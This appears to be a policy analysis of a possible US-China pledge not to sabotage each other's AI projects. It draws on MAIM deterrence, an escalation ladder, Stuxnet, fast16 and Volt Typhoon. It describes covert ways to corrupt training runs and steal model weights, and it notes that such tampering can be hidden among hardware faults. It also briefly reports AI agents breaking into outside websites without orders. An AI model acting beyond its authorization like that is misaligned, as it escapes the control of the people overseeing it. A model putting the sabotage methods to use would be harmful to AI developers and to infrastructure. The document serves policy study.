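# Where Export Controls and Espionage End and Sabotage Begins in AI Restraint Pledges

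## What a pledge not to sabotage rival AI would promise

A non-sabotage pledge is a state's public promise not to sabotage or attack another state's artificial intelligence projects. The idea mainly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems. Analysts have proposed such a pledge, but as of early December 2026 no government appears to have made one.

An opponent could target several parts of a large AI project. Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model. Training takes place on AI chips, which are processors built for training or running AI models. Data centers house thousands of these chips and need a great deal of power and cooling. An opponent could refuse to sell the chips, spoil the training, copy the weights, break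 the cooling or bomb the building.

It is hard to say what a pledge not to sabotage rival AI would promise, because "sabotage" can be defined narrowly or broadly. At its narrowest, it means deliberate destruction. At its broadest, it covers any act meant to hold back a rival's project, which could include export controls (a state's legal limits on selling or passing goods, software or know-how to foreigners). Espionage means secretly obtaining information that its holder wants to keep, without altering the thing spied on. It is different from sabotage in principle, but spies and saboteurs often need the same access. A government that makes the pledge without defining sabotage promises rather little, because it can call whatever it still wants to do something else.

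### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

The best-known account of the motive for sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper is about superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) and what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to build it.

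The argument for sabotaging a rival's AI project covers two cases. If the rival loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, including states that had no part in building it. If the rival keeps control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly", for example by locating all of its opponents' nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defense that works. In both cases, a state that waited would have left its survival to others, so, on this argument, it has a reason to act early. Great powers have reasoned this way before, as when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

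From this, Hendrycks and colleagues derive mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dared strike because both would be ruined. MAIM works only if attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one, and they argue that it is. No current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state that understands this expects rivals to disable its project before completion, so it does not bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, whether or not either has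 said so.

Proponents of this view argue that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, and that a promise to give it up would remove the only thing restraining a reckless government. They also expect little from treaties to halt dangerous AI work, because militaries want the capabilities such treaties would forbid. Without a way to verify compliance, they argue, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

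### The escalation ladder

Deterrence by sabotage is risky because the victim may mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want AI powers to do as nuclear strategists once did and spell out an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts from mild to grave. Their example has five rungs.

| Rung, from the bottom | Acts | Line crossed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
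| 1 | Spying on AI developers' workplace messages, staff devices and facilities | None |
| 2 | Stealing model weights; covertly degrading training runs; cyberattacks that make chips fail more often | Covert sabotage threshold |
| 3 | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code | Overt sabotage threshold |
| 4 | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants | Kinetic threshold |
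| 5 | Large-scale attacks on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI | Escalation to broader hostilities |

The first rung of the escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" is espionage, which the paper describes as easy. A spy could get into most companies through a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack. On the second rung, an insider who has been planted or blackmailed alters the training data, or hackers corrupt the weights during training, so that the finished model performs disappointingly. This sabotage is hard to detect because developers cannot predict exactly how a training run will turn out even without interference. An attack on the third rung, such as one on a cooling system, is hard to miss. According to the paper, the fourth rung, a physical attack on datacenters, would probably not be needed.

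Stealing model weights by copying them leaves the original intact and would ordinarily count as espionage. The ladder nevertheless places it above the covert sabotage threshold, next to corrupting training runs, without explanation. The accompanying text describes saboteurs tampering with weights but doesn't mention theft. In the next chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss stolen weights as an information security problem and call it implausible that companies could keep a superpower out. Two governments could therefore both renounce "covert sabotage" in good faith and still disagree about whether the pledge covers stealing weights, the most valuable thing either could steal.

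Export controls are not on the ladder. That same later chapter covers them under nonproliferation and compares them to limits on uranium and chemical precursors. The stated aim is to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Yet the chapter's smuggling example is a shipment that goes to Singapore under a valid license and then illegally to China, which is the rival superpower rather than a rogue actor in that sense. Anyone who treats the ladder as the list of hostile acts is therefore assuming that withholding chips is not one, an assumption China does not accept.

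### The case for renouncing it

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, proposes roughly the opposite policy. RAND is an American research organization that does much of its work for the U.S. government. Mazarr thinks the threat behind MAIM is not believable. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because nobody can say which step in a rival's progress to stop. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

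His worst fear is that, in the meantime, the two governments would watch each other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, each ready to attack on a guess. He also disputes the nuclear analogy. Mutual assured destruction held because both sides could retaliate after being hit, so striking first gained nothing, whereas striking first is part of MAIM.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit "not to preempt the other's AI progress", and he suggests that Washington adopt this as official doctrine. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on AI programs in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. It would reduce its vulnerability by dispersing, hiding and hardening its AI infrastructure and by preparing the wider society for AI-related attacks. He treats reducing vulnerability as the most important of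 these measures, and he concedes that the promises would not be enough alone because the two countries trust each other too little.

The second measure limits what the first can mean. A country that promises restraint while seeking "maximum possible knowledge" of its rival's programs must allow spying under the promise, or it will be in breach from the first day. His pledge must therefore draw a line somewhere above spying, the ladder's bottom rung, but he does not say where. "Preempt" suggests a strike before the rival finishes, but he does not say whether it also covers slowly corrupting training data or stealing a finished model. The fourth measure also creates some friction, because the more each side hides its data centers, the harder the other will try to get inside them.

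The proposal also depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side gains control in a single moment. If he is right, the temptation to break the pledge will stay modest. It would be much stronger if progress came in a sudden leap or if leaders merely believed that it would, and Mazarr grants that perceptions count for at least as much as reality.

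### Whether a promise would hold

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In that first game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

The textbook form of the dilemma explains how both can be true. Let T be the payoff to a state that sabotages while its rival holds back, R the payoff when both hold back, P the payoff when both sabotage, and S the payoff to a state that holds back and gets sabotaged. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when

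T > R > P > S.

If its rival holds back, a state does better by sabotaging (T) than by also holding back (R). If its rival sabotages, the state still does better by sabotaging (P) than by holding back (S). Both states therefore sabotage and receive P, although both would have preferred R.

A promise changes these payoffs only if breaking it carries a penalty, c. When one state holds back, the other does better by also holding back if c is greater than T − R, the extra payoff from sabotaging a restrained rival. But if the promise lapses as soon as the other side attacks, mutual sabotage remains a stable outcome alongside mutual restraint, and which one the two states reach depends on what each suspects the other will do.

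The result is weaker evidence about the world than it may seem, because mutual sabotage follows from choosing a prisoner's dilemma as the model. Mazarr would presumably reject that choice, since he thinks attacks on a rival's AI would mostly fail or backfire, in which case T is not the best payoff. The extensions are more informative. Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might yield, then repeated rounds, then the possibility of preemptive strikes, and reports that each makes the competition worse. The finding on repeated rounds is surprising because in many textbook games the prospect of future dealings makes cooperation possible. Conditions for cooperation, specifically on nonproliferation, appear only when the model includes dangers that build up for both players, such as misuse or systems that escape control.

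*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reviews ways the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. That promise binds a state that expects to win, whereas a pledge not to sabotage rival AI binds one that fears losing. A government that believed the first promise would have less reason to break the second.

Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk". They are so easy to give that a government with bad intentions would give them too, which makes them poor evidence of intent. A public pledge is somewhat better evidence because it "ties hands", in the language of the field. A government that breaks it faces embarrassment at home and distrust abroad. But Patell and Guest doubt that the embarrassment would be great enough. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially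 if the country gained by it. Foreign governments can punish only in later dealings, and a state on the verge of overwhelming power may not care about those. Governments also change, so even if a rival believes this year's promise is sincere, it can't know who will be in office when the promise comes due.

Much of this carries over to sabotage. A state that believes its rival is months from dominance has a strong reason to break its word, and little reason to worry about its reputation in a world the rival will run. Sabotage poses a further difficulty because a state's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out, so a pledge is weakest against the acts that are easiest to hide. The whole world may notice sabotage on the third rung of the ladder, but a victim of sabotage on the second may blame a bad training run, and then c is close to zero.

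Among stronger devices, Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow than in money spent up front to show good faith, which an aggressive state would gladly pay to buy time. Under escrow, a state hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks the commitment, although somebody would still have to prove a breach that involved covert sabotage. Patell and Guest see some hope because rival governments do not know for certain that AI dominance is possible, or that anyone is about to achieve it. A nervous government may therefore need only a little reassurance to refrain from attacking, and several weak signals together might provide it.

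### Where the U.S.-China talks stand

The U.S. and Chinese governments have so far talked about accidents and misunderstandings. On September 20, 2026, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

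Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping adopted the idea at their summit in Washington a few days later. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and, separately, a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' statements, which are similar in substance but differ in wording, since the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not settle which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. An investor quoted in The Straits Times wondered whether a stolen model would count as an incident.

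A pledge might need an incident channel, though the channel is not itself a promise of restraint. Earlier in the year, autonomous AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into outside websites without anyone ordering them to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also cited by The Straits Times, said that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Whether a non-sabotage pledge stayed in force would depend on that conversation.

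On November 10 Bessent said the two sides planned to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the U.S. Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. At the meeting Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua carried by Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

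After returning home, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Press accounts of the September and November meetings report neither a promise about sabotage nor a separate November session of the dialogue.

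A non-sabotage pledge could follow the model of November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, then the U.S. president, agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* discusses that commitment alongside the Shenzhen understanding. The 2024 commitment was a political statement, not a treaty, and two governments can make parallel declarations of this kind in a single sentence each, without inspectors or ratification. This method can leave the terms unclear, as it did in Shenzhen. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry, in its account, refers to human control over AI in general but not to limits on military systems. If a summit produced a pledge against sabotage with the same ambiguity, each side could later claim to have agreed to something different.

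### What the law already forbids, and four tests

A pledge would add little to existing law on the most severe forms of sabotage. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A peacetime missile strike on a data center breaks that rule unless the attacker can claim self-defense, and a cyberattack that wrecked a power station probably would too. The ban on threats is also a problem for a doctrine that relies on threatening such attacks.

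International law is less clear about less severe acts. Customary law, the body of rules that grows from what states do and accept as binding, prohibits coercive intervention, which means forcing another state's decisions on matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Lawyers could argue either way about whether secretly ruining a training run is coercive. The victim does not know that anyone is pressing it to change course, yet it has lost control of something it had chosen to do. States must also respect one another's sovereignty, their authority over their own territory, and Patell and Guest note that the United States has publicly pledged this in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Governments disagree, however, about whether a computer intrusion that breaks nothing violates sovereignty. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying.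 States spy on one another and prosecute the spies they catch under their own criminal law.

A non-sabotage pledge would therefore matter most for acts in the middle, which are easy to deny and on which the law is unsettled. Four tests help to sort and compare these acts, though no treaty contains them.

- **Means.** An act counts as sabotage if it enters or tampers with another state's systems, goods or territory without consent.
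- **Effect.** An act counts if it destroys, disables, degrades or delays the project, and the size of the damage matters.
- **Purpose.** An act counts if its aim is to hold the rival back, and does not if it serves some other end.
- **Readiness.** An act counts if it leaves behind a way to do damage later, at will.

The same act can meet one test and fail another, so the pledge's wording matters a great deal. Stealing model weights involves a break-in, so it meets the test of means, but the victim's model runs as well as before. Refusing to sell chips involves no break-in but may still slow the buyer's project. Hidden access to a power company's network that was planted and never used has done no damage when someone finds it, though it still meets the test of readiness. The test of purpose is the hardest to apply, because the evidence is mostly what the acting government says about itself,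 and governments often have several reasons at once. Covertly degrading a training run should be easy to classify, because it involves a break-in, does damage, and has hardly any use other than to hold the rival back. But the victim first has to discover that the failure was not an accident.

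## Stuxnet and damage made to look like malfunction

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Even the narrowest definition of sabotage covers such deliberate destruction. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from putting out fires.

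AWS splits each region into at least three "availability zones", far enough apart that an accident in one should leave the others running. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, and several large banks reported disruptions. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and went offline when it lost another in April. On September 15, Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

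The strikes clearly did damage, but their purpose is debatable. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because AWS hosts U.S. military work there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* quotes a slightly different reason from Iran's Fars News Agency, which said the aim was to "identify the role" of the data centers in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The U.S. military runs an unclassified version of Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, on AWS, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. If Iran's explanation is sincere, it was attacking a military supplier and had no particular wish to hold back American AI. A pledge that prohibited attacks based only on their purpose might then not cover the strikes.

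They also took place during a war, in retaliation for a U.S.-Israeli campaign, and on the territory of two other countries. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) argues that once a data center contributes meaningfully to military activity, the commercial work it hosts is exposed too. Two governments drafting a pledge would have to decide whether it holds in wartime and whether it protects a company's buildings abroad.

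Iran has not tried to hide its part. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to AI firms that he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July, about three months after Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had gone offline, the Guards claimed to have destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). An attacker has reason to take credit, sometimes for more than it did, if it wants to frighten others, but has reason to stay quiet if it only wants a rival's project to go badly.

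### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of quiet sabotage. SecurityWeek, like most accounts, attributes it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The worm targeted Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. A centrifuge can break if it runs outside a narrow safe range.

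Stuxnet reached the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges and pushed the machines outside their normal operating range for limited periods, then let them return to normal. Throughout, the operators' screens showed normal readings. Engineers who investigated a broken machine therefore saw no sign of an attack. They could suspect several ordinary causes, because the centrifuges at Natanz were an old, unreliable design that broke fairly often anyway. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to watch the machines and report by radio.

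The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet, a little over a tenth of those installed at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, based this estimate on United Nations inspectors' reports of machines removed in late 2009 and early 2010. Some of those machines would presumably have failed anyway, and Iran has acknowledged only limited damage.

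There is much less agreement about how long this delayed Iran. According to Sanger, Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the effect was small and that Iran may even have gained from the attack, since its enrichment capacity grew over the period and the discovery of the worm exposed weaknesses it could then fix. These views conflict less than they seem to, because output can rise and still be lower than it would have been without the attack, a level nobody can observe.

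Stuxnet broke centrifuges, so it counts as sabotage on any definition, whoever is right about the delay. But if a pledge forbade only acts that "significantly delay" a project, the parties could argue about a case like Stuxnet for years, even with inspectors counting the machines, and hardly any AI project has inspectors.

### Wrong answers instead of broken machines

Computations are most of what a saboteur could damage at an AI developer, and there is now a documented case of sabotage aimed at computations. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of malware with core components from 2005 (SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026)). Fast16 altered running engineering and physics software so that it gave slightly wrong results. SentinelOne thinks such small, systematic errors could slow a research program, wear down equipment designed with the faulty figures or contribute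 to a catastrophic failure.

An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 made this check less useful by spreading to other machines on the same network, so that they would give the same wrong answer.

SentinelOne could not establish exactly which calculations the attackers had targeted. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two of the targeted programs, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware falsified results only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density that uranium can reach only when a nuclear weapon's explosives compress it. The attackers had also tailored the malware to as many as ten versions of the software, which suggests that they followed their target's updates over several years.

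The effect is harder to establish than the aim. Symantec believes fast16 probably delayed work on a nuclear weapon, but it infers this from the code, because no record of how the users reacted has come to light. The one hint of their reaction is that the attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after they had covered a newer one. Perhaps the users noticed something odd, suspected the software before they suspected an enemy, and went back to the old version, so the attackers began to target that version too.

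Nobody has proved who made fast16. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) calls it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says the attackers used it against Iran. Its name appears in leaked files of the U.S. National Security Agency, in a list that helped the agency's hackers avoid clashing with other states' operations. In the entry for fast16, the agency tells them there is nothing to see and to carry on. This suggests the agency knew about fast16, but doesn't show that the agency wrote it.

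*A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, classifies silently changing the results of engineering simulations as a full military operation, more than intelligence gathering. Antiy does not speak for Beijing, but it draws the line between spying and sabotage where an American drafter might, at the point where the intruder starts changing things.

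### How a training run could fail without anyone suspecting

Training an AI model is also a very large computation. Developers can forecast some overall measures of a run quite well, but they are less sure how good the finished model will be at a particular task, such as writing software or planning a long project. If it turns out worse than they hoped, they will look for the cause in the data, the model's design and their own mistakes, and could miss that someone had interfered with the run.

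Saboteurs can also hide damage among ordinary hardware faults. When the American company Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A few more each week would not stand out much, although they would waste time and money.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a bad result is. Let s be the chance, judged beforehand, that a rival tampered with a run. Let a be the chance that a tampered run disappoints, and b the chance that an untouched run disappoints anyway. The chance that a disappointing run was the victim of tampering is then

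sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 5%, a is 80% and b is 20%. The probability of tampering is then about 17%, so the developer would be right to look for its own mistake first. If a drone has left a hole in the roof, b is practically zero and the probability is close to 100%. Better forecasts of training runs would also help developers identify tampering. If b were 2%, the probability of tampering after the same disappointing run would be about two in three.

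The formula also shows how a pledge could produce false accusations. If a and b stay the same but relations worsen until the government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is tampering, the probability that the same disappointing run was sabotaged becomes 63%. A government might therefore accuse an innocent rival when relations are tense, or tolerate a real violation when they are calm.

Developers can check for this kind of sabotage by saving the model at intervals, repeating short stretches of training on separate machines and comparing the results. Repeating a whole run might cost as much as the original. The second set of machines also needs to be properly isolated from the first, as fast16 shows. According to Balents, this year's U.S. defense authorization act provides for a Pentagon policy on AI cybersecurity that covers tampering with models.

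Secrecy also creates a problem for deterrence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a world in which countries slow one another's AI work through threats of sabotage, much like the MAIM standoff. They think it stays stable only if rivals can see a good deal of each other's projects and can readily interfere with them. Security would have to keep AI models away from terrorists but still be weak enough for rival governments to get in, which would be hard to achieve. Covert degradation may slow a rival, but it doesn't warn one that blames its own engineers for the failures. Being able to see into each other's projects would also help a pledge, since each side could check its suspicions before acting on them.

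### Which damage counts

Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as a well-defined technical task. They call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear boundaries. Existing definitions of damage support this view, because they differ on whether a training run that finishes but yields a worse model counts as damaged.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) is a nonbinding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. It defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Stuxnet clearly meets this definition. The experts disagreed about operations that stop something from working without breaking it. Most would count such an operation as an attack if restoring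 the system requires replacing physical parts. Some would also count it if the owner has to reinstall the operating system or essential data, and a few would count any loss of usability.

Most of the experts also thought that data is not an "object" under present law. Model weights are data, so if an intruder corrupts them and the chips keep working, there is no damage under the majority's reading unless physical harm was a foreseeable result, for example because the model was going to run a power grid. Even the experts who would count any loss of usability as damage would have trouble with a model that works but performs worse than it should.

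The definition is narrow because it comes from the law of armed conflict, where calling something an attack triggers the rules on what soldiers may target. The experts were not trying to list everything a government should refrain from in peacetime, so a pledge that used their definition would leave out the sabotage that is easiest to deny.

Section 18 of the United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023, which makes sabotage a crime, goes much further. It defines damage to include alteration, interference, and even a temporary loss or reduction of function, usefulness or reliability. It covers damage to electronic systems and information, among other assets. A prosecutor must also show that the accused intended the damage or was reckless about it, that they knew or should have known their purpose was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and that there was a link to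 a foreign power.

| Act | Tallinn: physical damage, or parts need replacing | Tallinn: any loss of usability | UK section 18: meaning of damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike on a data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuxnet's broken centrifuges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering that makes chips fail early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fast16's false results | Only if physical harm was foreseeable | Arguable | Yes |
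| Training run that finishes with a worse model | No | Arguable | Yes |

The British definition is the only one of these that clearly covers the weaker model, but copying it whole into a pledge would be a mistake. A reduction in "availability" might be stretched to cover a refusal to sell chips, which is a separate dispute. Two rival governments would also each decide for themselves what the words meant, without the judge and jury who would settle it in Britain. The difficulty that came up at Natanz applies here too, because saying that a model is less useful than it would have been requires comparing it with a model that nobody trained.

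A pledge can avoid most of this by forbidding the interference itself, without requiring proof of how much harm it caused. Investigators may be able to show that someone altered a file even if no one can tell how much better the model would have been without the change, but finding the alteration may take a long time. Someone uploaded part of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, nearly ten years before SentinelOne published its analysis, and almost none of the scanners flagged it.

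### The four tests and a possible wording

Covertly degrading a training run meets both the means test and the effect test if it succeeds. A failed attempt would still meet the means test, which is another reason to base the pledge on that test.

Purpose is easier to judge here than for many other acts. Investigators could tell from the code, without asking any government about its motives, that Fast16 ignored crash tests and interfered with what looked like nuclear weapons work. But whoever wrote it would probably defend that purpose. A government that spoiled a rival's training run could likewise say, and might believe, that it had stopped a dangerous system. A pledge that excused sabotage done for good reasons would therefore excuse nearly all sabotage.

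Some covert sabotage also meets the test of readiness. Fast16 was designed to stay inactive on a computer until the right kind of simulation ran, so an inspector who found it before then would have found only the capacity to do damage. The hidden access an attacker gains before an attack needs separate treatment because spies want it too.

A pledge could cover this ground with one sentence:

> Neither state will alter, impair or destroy the data, software, hardware or supporting infrastructure of the other's AI projects without the owner's consent, whether or not the harm is permanent or measurable.

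This wording covers a bombed data center, a damaged cooling system and a secretly spoiled training run. It does not cover copying, which leaves the original intact, or a refusal to sell new chips, which changes nothing the buyer already has. Governments would probably ask for a wartime exception, which Iran could have invoked in March.

The sentence makes no exception for a state that sincerely believes its rival is about to lose control of an AI system. Supporters of MAIM would object. An exception would answer their objection, but the state planning the sabotage would itself decide whether the exception applied.

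## Volt Typhoon and network access planted in advance

Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network to disrupt it later. The network keeps working until then, so a pledge against altering or destroying a rival's equipment would not obviously forbid pre-positioning. AI projects are exposed partly through networks their developers do not run, since a data center depends on a power company and usually on a water utility.

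### What the 2024 advisory reported

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the U.S. government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024 the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI published an advisory about the group with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), lists confirmed break-ins mainly in the communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater sectors, on the U.S. mainland and in territories such as Guam. The hackers had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years.

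The hackers usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or other device that faces the internet. They then looked for an administrator's password and used it to reach the domain controller, a server that checks log-ins. There they copied the database of accounts, probably cracked the scrambled passwords on their own computers, and came back with valid credentials. After that they often looked for a way from the office network into operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They mostly used administrative tools already on the victims' machines, which left little malware to find.

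The agencies had no blackout as evidence, so they inferred the hackers' aim from their behavior. Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little except look around and renew their access. In one network they probably copied the account database from three domain controllers over four years. Security companies had also seen the group collect passwords and then go quiet without stealing other data. The hackers tried equipment makers' default passwords on control systems. Some of their access would have let them tamper with the heating and cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls. In one confirmed case, they had reached one control system and could have moved on to a second. The agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt these services, and feared that it would do so in a crisis or war.

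IBM's *Are attackers already embedded in U.S. critical infrastructure networks?* reports that Anne Neuberger, then a White House cyber official, saw little espionage value in water and grid systems. That is a little too strong, because a military planner might want to know how electricity reaches a naval base without ever intending to cut the supply. But it is hard to see why someone who wanted only that information would keep renewing the passwords for years.

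### China's denial and the accusations against the United States

China denies responsibility. Its officials usually blamed a criminal group or turned the accusation back on Washington, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports claiming that U.S. intelligence agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story to get money from Congress.

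The Wall Street Journal later reported that Chinese officials took a different tone in private. At a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, linked the intrusions to American military support for Taiwan, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper as calling the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The account comes from U.S. officials, mostly unnamed. If they understood Wang correctly, China wanted the access to discourage American support for Taiwan, and its motive had no particular connection to AI.

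China has made a similar complaint about the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. According to an AP report carried by Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that the NSA had exploited a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service to steal information from staff members' phones in 2022, and had used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the center. MLex's *China accuses US NSA of cyberattacks against Beijing's timekeeping hub* (2025) summarizes the charge as escalating intrusions from 2022 to 2024.

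These are mostly allegations of theft and attempted entry, but the ministry stressed what could have followed. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, a Chinese state media report, lists communication failures, power cuts, paralyzed transport and failed space launches. The U.S. agencies had reasoned about Volt Typhoon in much the same way, from what its access would permit. Their case is stronger in one respect, because they could show that the hackers stayed for years and took little besides passwords, whereas the Chinese ministry described an intruder who was also stealing secrets.

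American officials have also described planting access of their own. *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2019), published in The New York Times, reported that the United States had placed computer code inside Russia's grid. The code could be used for surveillance or attack, according to a reprint in the NZ Herald. Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* noted that the United States had probed the grid since at least 2012 and that there was no evidence it had ever turned off the power. Washington wanted partly to warn Moscow and partly to be ready for a serious conflict, according to WTOP's *US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia* (2019). Supporters called the policy overdue because U.S. officials had warned for years that Russia was planting malware in American power plants and pipelines.

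GZERO Media (2019) compared the Russian operation to mining a harbor. The comparison is partly apt, since a mine also does nothing until it is needed, and nobody would describe laying one as intelligence gathering. Unlike a mine, however, the code could also send back information.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Volt Typhoon was still active in late 2026. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in early 2026 that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon had spent 2025 getting inside the "control loop" of American utilities, the system that manages their physical processes. In remarks reposted on SoylentNews, he said everything the group took was useful only for disruption, not as intellectual property. Dragos sells protection against such groups, but his account matches what CISA reported two years earlier.

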